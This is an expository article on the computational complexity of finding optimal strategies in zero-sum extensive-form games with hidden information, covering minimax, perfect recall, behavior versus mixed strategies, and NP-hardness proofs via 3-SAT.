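# Computing optimal strategies in two-person zero-sum games with hidden information

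## Game trees, hidden information and the value of a game

In a two-person zero-sum game, one player wins whatever the other loses. Chess and two-player poker are examples. John von Neumann worked out the basic theory in 1928, and Harold Kuhn gave the general description of such games as trees in 1953. In many of these games, some information is hidden, as in poker, where players cannot see each other's hands. When information is hidden, good play usually involves randomizing, so computing an optimal strategy means finding the probability with which to make each move.

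The difficulty of that computation depends heavily on whether the players forget anything. The computer scientists Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo (1992) showed that if neither player forgets anything, an algorithm can find an optimal strategy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree. They also proved that if a player does forget, even determining whether he can guarantee himself a certain payoff is NP-hard. We can explain most of the terms in these results with one very small game.

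### A game as a tree

Player 1 lays a coin on the table, heads up or tails up. Player 2 then guesses which. Player 1 pays him a dollar if he is right and nothing if he is wrong.

A game tree, or extensive form, is a branching diagram of a game in which each branching point is a position where a player must choose and each branch is a move. Play starts at the root and ends at a leaf, which lists the resulting payoffs. In heads-or-tails, player 1 chooses between two branches at the root. Each leads to a position where player 2 also has two choices, so the tree has four leaves. At the two leaves where the guess matches the coin, player 2 gets 1 and player 1 gets −1; at the other two, both get 0. The payoffs at every leaf add up to zero, so one number per leaf is enough, and for now player 2's payoff is the easiest to follow.

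A chance move is a branching that neither player controls and that is decided by fixed, known probabilities. The root would be a chance move if player 1 tossed the coin instead of placing it. The standard example is the deal in a card game. Farina (2024), in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, treats chance as an extra, fictitious player who always draws from the same distribution. In a tree with chance moves, the players care about the expected payoff, which is the average over the possible draws.

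If the coin lies in plain view, we can solve the game by a simple method called backward induction, which starts next to the leaves and works up to the root. At the position after heads, player 2 can say "heads" for 1 or "tails" for 0, so he says "heads" and the position is worth 1 to him. At the position after tails, he says "tails", which is also worth 1. At the root, player 1 loses 1 whichever side he chooses, so the game is worth a dollar to player 2.

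The same procedure works on any tree in which the players see everything. Each position's value is the largest among its branches when one player moves, the smallest when the opponent moves, and the average at a chance move. One pass over the tree is enough. The method works because the best move at a position everyone can see depends only on the part of the tree below it, not on what might have happened on other branches.

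### Hiding the coin

Now player 1 covers the coin with her hand. The tree keeps the same root, four leaves and payments, but player 2 can no longer tell his two positions apart. The tree represents this by joining them into one information set, a set of positions that the player to move cannot distinguish. He must make the same choice at every position in the set. The positions must also offer the same moves, as Farina notes, because a player always knows what he is allowed to do.

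A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes one choice at each of a player's information sets. When player 2 can see the coin, he has two information sets and so four pure strategies: always say "heads", always say "tails", name what he sees, or name the opposite. When the coin is covered, he has one information set and only two pure strategies, "heads" and "tails", so he can no longer use the plan that won him a dollar every time.

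Each of the two remaining plans fails against an opponent who expects it. If player 1 knows that player 2 will say "heads", she lays the coin tails up. If he can predict her choice, she loses the dollar. Both players therefore need a mixed strategy, a probability distribution over pure strategies from which the player draws once before play.

Let p be the probability that player 1 picks heads and q the probability that player 2 guesses heads. He is right with probability

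pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If q is 1/2, this comes to 1/2 whatever p is, so player 2 can guarantee himself an average of half a dollar. If p is 1/2, it also comes to 1/2 whatever q is, so player 1 can prevent him from averaging more, and neither can guarantee a better result. If she picks heads 70% of the time and he knows it, he can guess heads every time and be right 70% of the time. If he guesses one side more often and she knows it, she can pick the other side, and he will be right less than half the time. When both play optimally, covering the coin reduces the guesser's chance of being right from 1 to 1/2.

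Fifty-fifty is a max-min strategy for each player, meaning one that maximizes the player's worst-case expected payoff. From here on, an optimal strategy means a max-min strategy. The worst case is against an opponent who knows the probabilities but not the result of the draw. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2025), in *The Complexity of Pure Maxmin Strategies in Two-Player Extensive-Form Games*, point out that in Matching Pennies, which is essentially this game, the 50–50 mixture does worse if the opponent sees the pick, since randomizing then doesn't help player 1.

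### Where backward induction breaks

Backward induction on the covered coin fails one step above the leaves, at player 2's information set. Guessing "heads" is worth 1 at one of his two positions and 0 at the other, and guessing "tails" is worth the reverse. He must make the same guess at both positions, so he needs to weight them by their probabilities. If the coin is heads with probability p, "heads" is worth p and "tails" is worth 1 − p.

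But player 1 chooses p higher up the tree, at a position the procedure has not yet reached, and nothing below player 2 determines it. The procedure can't settle her choice first either, because her best pick depends on his guess. If she picks heads, he should say "heads", but then she should pick tails, so he should say "tails", and then she should pick heads again. Working one position at a time therefore can't settle either choice, and both have to be found in a single calculation.

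The reasoning becomes circular and fails only when someone with a stake in the guess makes the hidden move. Suppose instead that a biased coin, which lands heads 70% of the time, replaces player 1 and the result stays hidden. Player 2 still cannot tell his positions apart, but he now knows how likely each one is. He guesses heads, and the game is worth 0.7 to him.

In a bigger game the weights can come from distant parts of the tree. Farina's running example is Kuhn poker, a small game played with a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts in a dollar and gets one card. Player 1 may bet a second dollar, and player 2 may then fold, losing the first dollar, or call, in which case the player with the higher card wins two dollars. If player 2 holds the Queen, player 1 is equally likely to have been dealt the King or the Jack. Suppose player 1 bets with every King and with a fraction j of her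 Jacks. When player 2 faces a bet, calling earns him (2j − 2)/(1 + j) on average and folding earns −1, so he should call if j is above 1/3 and fold if it is below.

So the right move with the Queen depends on how often player 1 bluffs with the Jack. She makes that decision at a separate information set, on a branch that play may not have taken. How often she should bluff depends, in turn, on how often player 2 calls with the Queen.

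### The minimax theorem

In heads-or-tails, the amount that player 2 could guarantee and the amount to which player 1 could hold him turned out to be the same. Von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes that this happens in every finite two-person zero-sum game. Write U(x, y) for player 1's expected payoff when she plays the mixed strategy x and her opponent plays y. Then

max over x of min over y of U(x, y) = min over y of max over x of U(x, y).

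On the left, player 1 commits to her probabilities and player 2 responds with whatever hurts her most. On the right, player 2 commits first and player 1 responds. Committing first is never an advantage, so the left side is at most the right side. Von Neumann proved that the two sides are equal when both players may randomize, so committing first is not a disadvantage either.

Announcing a strategy first can be a disadvantage when players use pure strategies. If player 1 has to announce a fixed pick, she gets −1. If player 2 has to announce a fixed guess, player 1 gets 0. The two sides of the equation therefore differ by a dollar with pure strategies, while with mixed strategies both equal −1/2.

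That common number is the value of the game, the expected payoff that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can prevent her from exceeding. By convention, it is stated as player 1's payoff. Heads-or-tails has value −1 when the coin is visible and −1/2 when it is covered, so the guesser's expected payoffs are 1 and 1/2.

The theorem also explains why so little of this subject needs the concept of a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. Li and colleagues note that in a zero-sum game, a pair of strategies is an equilibrium exactly when both strategies are max-min. To see why, suppose (x, y) is an equilibrium and gives player 1 the payoff u. Player 2 cannot reduce her payoff below u by deviating, so x guarantees her u. She cannot get more than u against y, so no strategy guarantees her more, and x is max-min. The same reasoning applies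 to y. Conversely, suppose x and y are both max-min. By the minimax theorem, x guarantees player 1 the value and y prevents her from getting more, so together they give exactly the value and neither player can gain by deviating alone.

If a two-person zero-sum game has several equilibria, any optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other, so each player can compute a strategy without knowing which equilibrium the opponent has in mind. Games that are not zero-sum can lack this property. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road can pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, but they have to agree on which.

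"Optimal" here means only that the strategy is max-min, so it protects against the worst-case opponent but may win less than it could against a weak one. A guesser who plays 50–50 wins half the time against everyone, including an opponent who picks heads 70% of the time, from whom he could have won 70 cents a round by always guessing heads.

### Not knowing and forgetting

A game has perfect information if every player always knows every earlier move, so each information set contains a single position. Heads-or-tails with the coin in view is an example. A player has perfect recall if he never forgets what he knew or did, even if other things stay hidden from him.

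Kuhn poker has perfect recall without perfect information. Neither player sees the other's card before the showdown, and the tree represents this with twelve information sets, six for each player. But both players remember their own card and every bet. Player 2 in the covered version of heads-or-tails also has perfect recall, because he never saw the pick and so has not forgotten it. Balko (2025), in *Algorithmic game theory*, observes that every game of perfect information also has perfect recall, but Kuhn poker shows that the converse is false.

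Balko illustrates actual forgetting with a one-player game. The player chooses A or B, forgets which, and then chooses X or Y. She wins only with A and X or with B and Y. Her two possible positions at the second step are in the same information set, even though her own earlier choice separates them. Once a player forgets like this, it matters whether she randomizes once before play or separately at each information set (a behavior strategy).

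### Linear programs

Backward induction fails on the covered coin because it settles one choice at a time. We can settle the choices together by solving a linear program, which is the problem of making a linear expression as large or as small as possible while satisfying a list of linear constraints. "Linear" means that the unknowns may be multiplied by constants and added, but not multiplied by one another.

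Player 2's problem in heads-or-tails takes this form. His unknowns are q, the probability of saying "heads", and w, the amount he can guarantee:

maximize w, subject to w ≤ q, w ≤ 1 − q, and 0 ≤ q ≤ 1.

The constraint w ≤ q covers the case in which player 1 picks heads, and w ≤ 1 − q covers tails. Her mixed strategies need no separate constraints, because the payoff against a mixture is an average of the payoffs against its parts, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Adding the two constraints gives 2w ≤ 1, so w is at most 1/2, and q = 1/2 achieves this value.

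Player 1 also has a linear program. She minimizes the amount u that she gives up, subject to u ≥ p and u ≥ 1 − p, and also gets 1/2. The two programs are duals. Every linear program has a dual, and von Stengel shows in *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form* that any solution satisfying the constraints of one program bounds the value of the other. If both programs have such solutions, their best values are equal. For the two players' programs in a zero-sum game, this equality is the minimax theorem.

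This method works for any game written as a payoff matrix, or normal form, which lists the expected payoffs for every pair of pure strategies. The linear program needs one unknown for each of the player's pure strategies, one more for the guaranteed amount, and one constraint for each of the opponent's pure strategies. Algorithms can solve linear programs in time polynomial in their size.

### What the complexity classes mean

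Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the resources a computer needs to answer them grow with the size of the input. For games, the usual question is whether player 1 can guarantee herself at least a given amount.

P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Computer scientists treat this as the meaning of "efficient", although the definition is generous. NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long the proof takes to find. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of whether there are 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a given list of names means looking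 up 44,850 pairs, but finding such a list may take much longer.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Tens of thousands of problems are NP-complete, and either all of them have fast algorithms or none do. Whether P equals NP was still open in December 2026, and Fortnow, like most in the field, believes the two differ.

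An NP-hardness result is limited in two ways. First, it concerns the worst case. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Fortnow remarks that good tools now solve or closely approximate many practical instances of NP-complete problems. Second, it does not imply that the running time must grow fully exponentially. Many theorists had assumed that it must for 3-SAT, the question of whether some assignment satisfies a logical formula built from three-part clauses. This assumption is called the exponential-time hypothesis, and in October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that it is false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows like n·log log n/√(log n) for n variables. The exponent therefore grows more slowly than n, but the running time is still far more than polynomial.

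The three remaining classes are PSPACE, EXP and NEXP. PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may take exponentially many steps because it can reuse that memory. EXP contains those it can answer in time exponential in a polynomial of the input length. NEXP relates to EXP as NP does to P, in that every "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that can be checked in exponential time. Each class in the order P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, NEXP contains the ones before it. It has been proved that P is smaller than EXP and that NP is smaller than NEXP, whether or not P equals NP.

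### Three ways to measure the size of a game

All of these definitions refer to the length of the input, and a game can be represented as input in at least three natural ways: by its tree, its payoff matrix or its rules. These can differ enormously in length, so a claim that some kind of game is "easy" or "hard" means little unless we know which representation it refers to.

Suppose player 1 lays down ten coins in a row, and player 2 wins the dollar only if he guesses the whole row. The tree has 1,024 positions for player 2 and 1,048,576 leaves. If the coins are covered, the payoff matrix is 1,024 by 1,024, with one entry for each leaf. If they are in view, a pure strategy for player 2 must specify a guess for each of the 1,024 rows he might see, and the number of such strategies has more than 3,000 digits. The matrix is then far too large to write out, but backward induction on the tree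 is still easy. Such growth in the number of strategies is common. Von Stengel cites a simplified poker game in which 13 information sets give 8,192 pure strategies.

So the linear program for matrices is efficient in the size of the matrix, but it may be useless to someone who starts from the tree. Similarly, backward induction takes time proportional to the size of the tree, but this is exponential in the size of the rules, since every added coin multiplies the number of leaves by four.

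Li and colleagues systematically compared games given as trees with games given as rules. Their rules are short programs that take a position and compute whose turn it is, the available moves and the payoff at a leaf. Such programs can describe a tree exponentially larger than themselves. With perfect information, determining what player 1 can guarantee is in P when the input is the tree, but PSPACE-complete (among the hardest problems in PSPACE) when the input is the rules. Backward induction can stay within polynomial memory by exploring one line of play at a time, but it still has to visit the whole tree.

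They found a similar jump in complexity for games with chance moves and perfect recall in which player 1 may use only pure strategies. The problem is NP-complete when the game is given as a tree and NEXP-complete when it is given as rules. If she may randomize, Koller and Megiddo's algorithm solves the tree version in polynomial time. Randomizing helps because a linear program needs variables that can change continuously, as probabilities can, and a pure strategy consists of all-or-nothing choices.

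*On the Complexity of Succinct Zero-Sum Games* studies games whose payoff matrix is compressed into a small logical circuit that computes any entry on request, so the input is exponentially shorter than the full table. Computing the exact value of such a game is EXP-hard, and because P is smaller than EXP, no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. Approximating the value to within a fixed error is easier. A randomized algorithm can do this in expected polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems.

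## Perfect recall and what changes when a player forgets

Koller and Megiddo's polynomial-time algorithm for game trees works only if the players have perfect recall. So far, that has meant that a player never forgets what he knew or did. This is enough for discussing poker, but a proof needs a condition we can check on the tree.

### The definition

A choice is a particular action at a particular information set, so betting with the King and betting with the Jack are different choices. Player 1 has perfect recall if, for any two positions in the same information set of hers, she made the same choices in the same order to reach them. Sakos (2025) defines the term this way in *Lecture 13*, and Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen explicitly include the information sets she passed through in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance*.

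A player who remembers all her choices can distinguish positions she reached by different choices, so those positions can't share an information set. In Kuhn poker, suppose player 1 holds the Jack and passes, and player 2 then bets. Player 1 has to fold or call without knowing whether player 2 has the Queen or the King, so her information set contains two positions. She reached both by passing with the Jack, so this set is consistent with perfect recall. In Balko's game, a player picks A or B, forgets which, and then picks X or Y. Her information set at the second step contains one position reached by A and another reached by B, so the game doesn't have perfect recall.

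Forgetting a card violates the condition just as forgetting a move does. If player 1 forgot her card after passing, one information set would contain positions with the lists "pass with the Jack" and "pass with the King". The condition also excludes absentmindedness, in which play can pass through the same information set twice. The later position has a longer list than the earlier one, so the two lists can't match.

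### Randomizing once or at every move

A behavior strategy gives a probability distribution over choices at each of a player's information sets. When the player reaches an information set, she draws a choice there, independently of her other draws. A behavior strategy is much shorter to write down than a mixed one. In the simplified poker game that von Stengel cites, a mixed strategy takes 8,191 numbers and a behavior strategy takes 13.

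A player who randomizes independently in each situation can't link her choices, whereas a mixed strategy can have her bluff in both of two situations half the time and in neither the other half. With perfect recall, this link doesn't help her. If the two situations lie on different branches, only one can come up. If one follows the other, she remembers what she did in the first and can act on it in the second.

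Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player has perfect recall, then for every mixed strategy there is a behavior strategy that reaches each leaf with the same probability, whatever the opponent does, and vice versa. Expected payoffs depend only on these probabilities, so the minimax theorem also holds for behavior strategies, and players with perfect recall lose nothing by using them.

A behavior strategy is easy to convert into a mixed one. The player makes all her draws before play instead of during it, one for each information set, and the results together form a pure strategy. As long as no play passes through the same information set twice, the timing of the draws makes no difference.

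For the other direction, Sakos's proof conditions the mixed strategy on reaching each information set. Take an information set I, and let s be the list of the player's own choices that leads there. Let r(s) be the probability that the plan she draws contains every choice in s, and let r(sc) be the probability that it also contains the choice c at I. At I, the behavior strategy makes the choice c with probability

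r(sc) / r(s).

This is the share of c among the plans that could have brought her to I. If r(s) is zero, she never gets there and any probabilities will do. Now follow a path on which she makes the choices c₁, c₂ and c₃. The behavior strategy makes all three with probability

r(c₁) × r(c₁c₂)/r(c₁) × r(c₁c₂c₃)/r(c₁c₂) = r(c₁c₂c₃),

which is the probability under the mixed strategy. The opponent's choices and the chance moves contribute the same factors in both cases, so every leaf keeps its probability. (The numbers r are the realization weights on which the sequence form rests.)

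The proof uses perfect recall to ensure that the same list leads to every position in I. If two positions in I have different lists, the ratio can differ between them, but a behavior strategy assigns only one distribution to I.

### A player who forgets one bit

The following game shows how much that can lower a player's payoff. Player 1 picks a bit x, 0 or 1, forgets it, and then picks a second bit y. Player 2 sees neither and guesses a bit g. Player 1 wins 1 from Player 2 if x and y are equal and g differs from them, and otherwise both get 0.

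With a mixed strategy she can guarantee 1/2. Before play she tosses a fair coin to choose between the plans "0, then 0" and "1, then 1". Her bits always match, and whatever player 2 guesses, he is wrong half the time. If he guesses at random, she can't get more than 1/2.

If she remembered x, Kuhn's recipe would turn this into a behavior strategy in which she tosses a coin for x and then repeats it, since all the plans that begin with 0 continue with 0 and all those that begin with 1 continue with 1. But she has forgotten x, so her two positions at the second pick form one information set. The recipe would have her pick 0 with probability 1 at one position and with probability 0 at the other.

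So let a be the probability that she picks x = 0, and b the probability that she picks y = 0. If player 2 guesses 1, she wins when both bits are 0, which has probability ab. If he guesses 0, she wins with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). Her guarantee is the smaller of these numbers, and a = b = 1/2 makes both of them 1/4. No other choice does better. The geometric mean of two numbers is never larger than their average, so

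√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)) ≤ (a + b)/2 + (2 − a − b)/2 = 1.

If she guarantees v, each square root on the left is at least √v, so 2√v ≤ 1 and v ≤ 1/4. Forgetting one bit halves what she can guarantee, because she now fails to match her own earlier choice half the time.

Suppose instead that player 2 commits first and player 1 responds. If he guesses 0 with probability q, she can always play "0, then 0" and win with probability 1 − q, or always play "1, then 1" and win with probability q. She needs no randomness for this, so her forgetting doesn't hurt her. The larger of q and 1 − q is at least 1/2, and he can hold her to 1/2 by choosing q = 1/2. So in behavior strategies, max-min is 1/4 and min-max is 1/2.

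This rules out an equilibrium. In any equilibrium of a zero-sum game, player 1's strategy guarantees her the equilibrium payoff, and player 2's strategy prevents her from getting more. Here that payoff would have to be at most 1/4 and at least 1/2, which is impossible. For example, if both players toss fair coins, she averages 1/4 but would do better by picking 0 both times.

The minimax theorem fails here because averaging two behavior strategies can produce outcomes that neither one produces. Averaging "always 0" and "always 1" as mixed strategies means tossing one coin to choose between the two plans, so the bits always match. Averaging them as behavior strategies means tossing a separate coin for each bit, so the bits can differ.

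*Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) gives a game with no equilibrium in behavior strategies. In *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), Emanuel Tewolde and co-authors rework it as a penalty shoot-out. The shooter picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before kicking, and she can score only if the picks agree. Her max-min payoff is 0 and the min-max is 1. Tewolde and co-authors also prove that a two-person zero-sum game has an equilibrium exactly when max-min equals min-max, whatever kind of strategy the players may use. If neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy, the gap between max-min and min-max is at most 2ε. The gap in the bit game is 1/4, so for any pair of strategies, one of the players can gain at least 1/8 by switching.

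Forgetting doesn't always reduce what a player can guarantee. Thompson (1952) proved in the RAND memorandum *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games* that perfect recall is necessary as well as sufficient for Kuhn's equivalence. Without it, some mixed strategies have no equivalent behavior strategy, but the player may not need them. In Balko's game she can settle on A and X in advance and win every time, because she has no opponent to exploit her predictability. Thompson showed that behavior strategies guarantee as much as mixed ones, for every assignment of payoffs to the leaves, exactly when the tree is equivalent in a certain sense to one with perfect recall. Balko's tree meets this condition, because the player might as well choose among its four leaves in a single move, but the bit game's tree does not.

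### Optimal probabilities that are not fractions

The next example changes one payoff in the bit game. If both bits are 1 and player 2 guesses 0, player 1 gets 2 instead of 1.

With a mixed strategy, she can play "0, then 0" with probability m and "1, then 1" otherwise. She then averages m when he guesses 1 and 2(1 − m) when he guesses 0. These are equal at m = 2/3, which guarantees her an average of 2/3. He can prevent her from averaging more by guessing 0 a third of the time.

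With a behavior strategy she averages ab when he guesses 1 and 2(1 − a)(1 − b) when he guesses 0. If she guarantees v, then √(ab) is at least √v, and √((1 − a)(1 − b)) is at least √(v/2). The earlier inequality now gives

√v + √(v/2) ≤ 1, so √v ≤ 2 − √2.

She reaches this bound only by using the same probability for both bits, a = b = 2 − √2, or about 0.586. That guarantees her (2 − √2)² = 6 − 4√2, about 0.343, which is little more than half of what a mixed strategy guarantees.

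This game has no chance moves and every payoff is 0, 1 or 2, yet her best probability and her guarantee are both irrational. Koller and Megiddo gave an example of the same kind in 1992 to show that max-min behavior strategies can need irrational numbers. An algorithm therefore can't output such a strategy exactly as a list of fractions. Hansen and colleagues remark that "finding" an optimal strategy is then, strictly speaking, not a well-defined computational problem, and they ask instead whether a player can reach a given payoff. In practice rounding does little harm. In this game, picking 0 with probability 0.586 guarantees her 0.3428 instead of 0.3431.

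The irrational numbers also show that the usual tool, linear programming, is unavailable. If a linear program has rational coefficients and an optimum, its optimal value is rational too, so it cannot be 6 − 4√2. The payoff here is not linear because it contains products such as ab. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, write a forgetful player's expected payoff as a polynomial in her behavior probabilities, with degree at most the number of decisions she may face in one play. They also show how to turn any polynomial into such a game, so finding the best behavior strategy can be as hard as maximizing polynomials in general. Players with perfect recall also multiply probabilities along a path, but Kuhn's theorem lets them return to mixed strategies, in which the payoff is linear.

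Hansen and colleagues found a smaller irrational example with no opponent at all. A player chooses L or R three times in a row and can never tell which of the three steps she is at, so all seven of her positions form one information set. She loses 2 if she chooses L every time, loses 1 if she chooses R every time, and otherwise breaks even. If she chooses L with probability p at each step, her expected payoff is

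−2p³ − (1 − p)³.

Her expected payoff is largest at p = √2 − 1, about 0.414, where she loses about 0.343 on average. Her only pure strategies are "always L" and "always R", so a mixed strategy loses at least 1. This player is absentminded, and she does better by randomizing at every move than by randomizing once. Even the easy direction of Kuhn's theorem fails in her game, because a choice drawn in advance for an information set applies each time she returns to it.

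### What a forgetful player can stand for

Thompson had in mind a player that is a team, which is a more natural reading than a person who forgets a bit they picked a moment ago. The team's members share a payoff, but they may be unable to agree on a common strategy between plays or to communicate adequately during one. In the bit game, the team could be two people in separate rooms who each write down one bit. Each knows only what happens in their own room, so the team as a whole "forgets" x when it chooses y.

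If the teammates can toss a coin together beforehand and hide the result from player 2, they can use the mixed strategy and win half the time. If each has to toss a coin alone, they are limited to behavior strategies and can guarantee only a quarter, although the game tree is the same. According to the abstract of *Behavior strategies, mixed strategies and perfect recall* (1995), mixed and behavior strategies carry different information when perfect recall fails, and both carry more than the information sets describe. For example, a player who drew the plan "0, then 0" and still follows it at her second move can work out that x was 0, even though her information set represents x as unknown to her. *Imperfect-Recall Games* leaves mixed strategies aside because they would amount to a form of memory.

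Software can also have imperfect recall. Tewolde and colleagues cite an example from earlier work, a driving assistant that takes over when the driver makes a serious mistake. It has to judge the driver's skill, but privacy rules forbid it to store information about that person. A program running on many machines may have to act on one of them without what it learned on another, as may copies of one program run by different users. Programmers also make players forgetful on purpose. To shrink a huge poker tree, they can merge positions that differ only in unimportant details of the past, and use the space they save for a finer description of the present. *Imperfect-Recall Games* describes such simplified trees as a key component of the first programs to beat the best humans at no-limit Texas hold'em.

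### Whether such games are well specified

The economist Reinhard Selten argued in his 1975 work on perfect equilibria that noncooperative games without perfect recall should be rejected as misspecified models, according to *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (Etessami, 2014). Selten's existence theorem, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, is for games with perfect recall, and much of the later literature routinely assumes it.

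The bit game supports the objection. If player 1 is one person who remembers her plan, she knows x, so the tree should not merge her two positions. If player 1 is two people who can't communicate, the tree should list them as two players with the same payoff.

That correction restores equilibria. With the two teammates and the guesser as three separate players, it is an equilibrium for all three to flip fair coins, which gives the team 1/4. Neither teammate can gain by changing one bit's probabilities alone, and the guesser is right equally often with either guess. In another equilibrium, both teammates always write 0 and the guesser always says 0. The team then gets nothing, and neither teammate can improve on that alone, since changing one bit only makes the bits differ. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows that equilibria of this kind, in which the choice at each information set is optimal with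 the player's other choices held fixed, can be arbitrarily worse than the player's best strategy. The corrected tree's equilibria therefore show where separate decision-makers might end up, rather than how much the team could guarantee if someone chose both strategies for them.

With software, a designer writes the program that every copy will run, and wants the best one given that the copies can't communicate. Tewolde and colleagues defend the forgetful model on these grounds, and add that it is clearer what software will and won't remember than what people will. They also explain that a model with hidden information but perfect recall can't replace it, because a single player with perfect recall never has to randomize. Some pure strategy always does as well as any other strategy. But suppose a company wants to learn what people like, and puts a recommendation program on many phones that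 can't contact it for a day. The copies have to randomize, because a fixed rule would show everyone the same thing and the company would learn very little.

Selten's view also requires that a rational player have perfect recall, and Ritzberger, in *Perfect Recall*, finds that this doesn't follow from rationality alone. He splits the condition into three parts: an ordering of the player's information sets, a requirement on memory, and her inability to deduce anything extra from her own past choices. Rationality doesn't imply the ordering, but he thinks one can argue that perfect recall follows if the information sets are partially ordered. Selten's view is therefore fairly well supported for a single person who makes decisions in a settled order. Selten is also right, in a sense, about the coarsened poker trees, which leave out things the player really knows. The programmers accept this error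 to get a tree small enough to work with.

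## How hard the problem is for players who forget

Teams, distributed software and simplified poker trees can all involve players who forget, so it matters how long it takes to compute good strategies for them. In 1992, Koller and Megiddo studied this through the problem of deciding whether player 1 can guarantee herself an expected payoff of at least t, given a game tree and a number t.

They proved that the question is NP-hard if player 1 forgets, even if player 2 has perfect recall and the tree has no chance moves. If player 1 may use only pure strategies, the question is also in NP and therefore NP-complete. An algorithm can verify a "yes" answer from her strategy by finding the best reply of an opponent with perfect recall, which takes linear time, and comparing the result with t.

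If player 2 forgets too and the tree has chance moves, finding his best reply can be NP-hard, so player 1's plan is no longer a proof that a computer can check quickly. Koller and Megiddo proved that the question for pure strategies is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The class Σ₂ᵖ consists of questions of the form "is there an x such that every y passes a certain test?", where x and y are short and the test takes polynomial time. Here x is player 1's plan and y is player 2's reply. Σ₂ᵖ contains NP and lies inside PSPACE, and most theorists believe that it is larger than NP.

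Li and colleagues showed that the problem is this hard even if player 1 sees everything and only player 2 forgets. In their game, player 1's plan amounts to laying a row of coloured tiles along the edge of a board, and she does well if nobody can legally extend that row to cover the whole board. Player 2 is a team of two that tries to extend it. Each teammate must name the tile at one random square without hearing the other's answer. Large penalties for contradicting each other force them to settle on a single tiling.

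### Turning a formula into a game

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". A literal is a variable or its negation. The formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Because 3-SAT is NP-complete, we can prove a game problem NP-hard by turning any such formula into a game whose solution reveals whether the formula is satisfiable. Li and colleagues do this with a game adapted from one by von Stengel and Françoise Forges:

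1. Player 2 picks one of the m clauses.
2. Player 1 sees the clause and names one of its variables.
3. Player 1 forgets the clause. She sees only the variable she named, and sets it to true or false.
4. She gets 1 if that value makes the clause true, and 0 otherwise.

The tree has only 6m leaves, so an algorithm can write it out quickly. All the positions where she sets a variable x are in one information set, whichever clause led there. A pure strategy therefore fixes one value for x, and her choices at step 3 together form a truth assignment for the whole formula.

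Suppose the formula is satisfiable. Player 1 chooses an assignment that makes every clause true. Whichever clause player 2 picks, player 1 names a variable in it whose literal is true under that assignment, then gives the variable its assigned value. She always wins, so her guaranteed payoff is 1.

Now suppose the formula is not satisfiable. The assignment in any of player 1's pure strategies makes at least one clause false, and she loses if player 2 picks that clause, whichever variable she names. If player 2 picks each clause with probability 1/m, every pure strategy wins with probability at most 1 − 1/m. A mixed strategy can't do better than the best of the pure strategies it mixes. Neither can a behavior strategy, which has an equivalent mixed strategy because no play passes through the same information set twice. An algorithm that could tell whether player 1 can guarantee a payoff of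 1 would therefore solve 3-SAT, whichever kind of strategy she uses.

If the player remembered the clause, she could set x to true after one clause and to false after another, and she would win on every formula. She gains nothing from memory exactly when the formula is satisfiable. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) shows that the gain from restoring a player's memory is hard to compute in general, because solving games with forgetful players is hard.

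### A formula with two variables

Two-literal clauses are enough for a small example. Take the formula

(x or y) and (x or not y) and (not x or y).

Setting both variables to true satisfies the formula. Player 1 therefore always wins by naming x if player 2 picks either of the first two clauses, naming y if player 2 picks the third, and always saying "true".

Now add a fourth clause, (not x or not y). Each of the four possible assignments makes exactly one clause false, so the formula is no longer satisfiable. What she can guarantee now depends on how she may randomize:

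- With a pure strategy she guarantees 0, because player 2 can pick the clause that her assignment makes false.
- With a mixed strategy she guarantees 3/4. She draws one of the four assignments at random and plays according to it at both steps. Each clause is false under only one of the four.
- With a behavior strategy she guarantees 1/2. She can toss a fair coin whenever she has to set a variable, and then she wins half the time.

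A behavior strategy can't do better. If she is more likely to set each variable to true than to false, Player 2 picks the fourth clause, where she wins only by setting a variable to false. Whichever variable she names, she sets it to false at most half the time. If she favours other values, he picks the clause that those values make false.

The same argument works for any unsatisfiable formula. So with behavior strategies, her guarantee is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and 1/2 if it is not. Even an algorithm that only estimated the guarantee to within 0.2 would solve 3-SAT.

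Hansen and colleagues modelled their reduction on Koller and Megiddo's, in which player 1 sets all three variables of the clause one after another and does not name a variable. Each time, she sees only the variable she is setting. She wins if at least one of the three values makes the clause true. If the formula is unsatisfiable and she uses a behavior strategy, player 2 can pick a clause in which each literal is false with probability at least 1/2. All three are then false with probability at least 1/8, so she can guarantee a win probability of at most 7/8.

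### Forgetting without an opponent

The problem remains hard if chance picks the clause instead of player 2. If every clause is equally likely, player 1's best average payoff is the largest fraction of clauses that a single assignment can satisfy. That fraction is 1 for a satisfiable formula and 3/4 for the four clauses above.

Chu and Halpern (2001), in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games*, proved a version of this for two cooperating players. One of their examples is pilots from the same airline who choose their own routes but share a goal. In the game they use for the proof, chance picks a clause from a Boolean formula and one of the clause's three literals. One player sees only the variable in that literal and sets its value, while the other sees only the clause and names a literal. Both players get 3 if the named literal is the one chance picked and the value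 makes it true, and nothing otherwise. They can get an average payoff of 1 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

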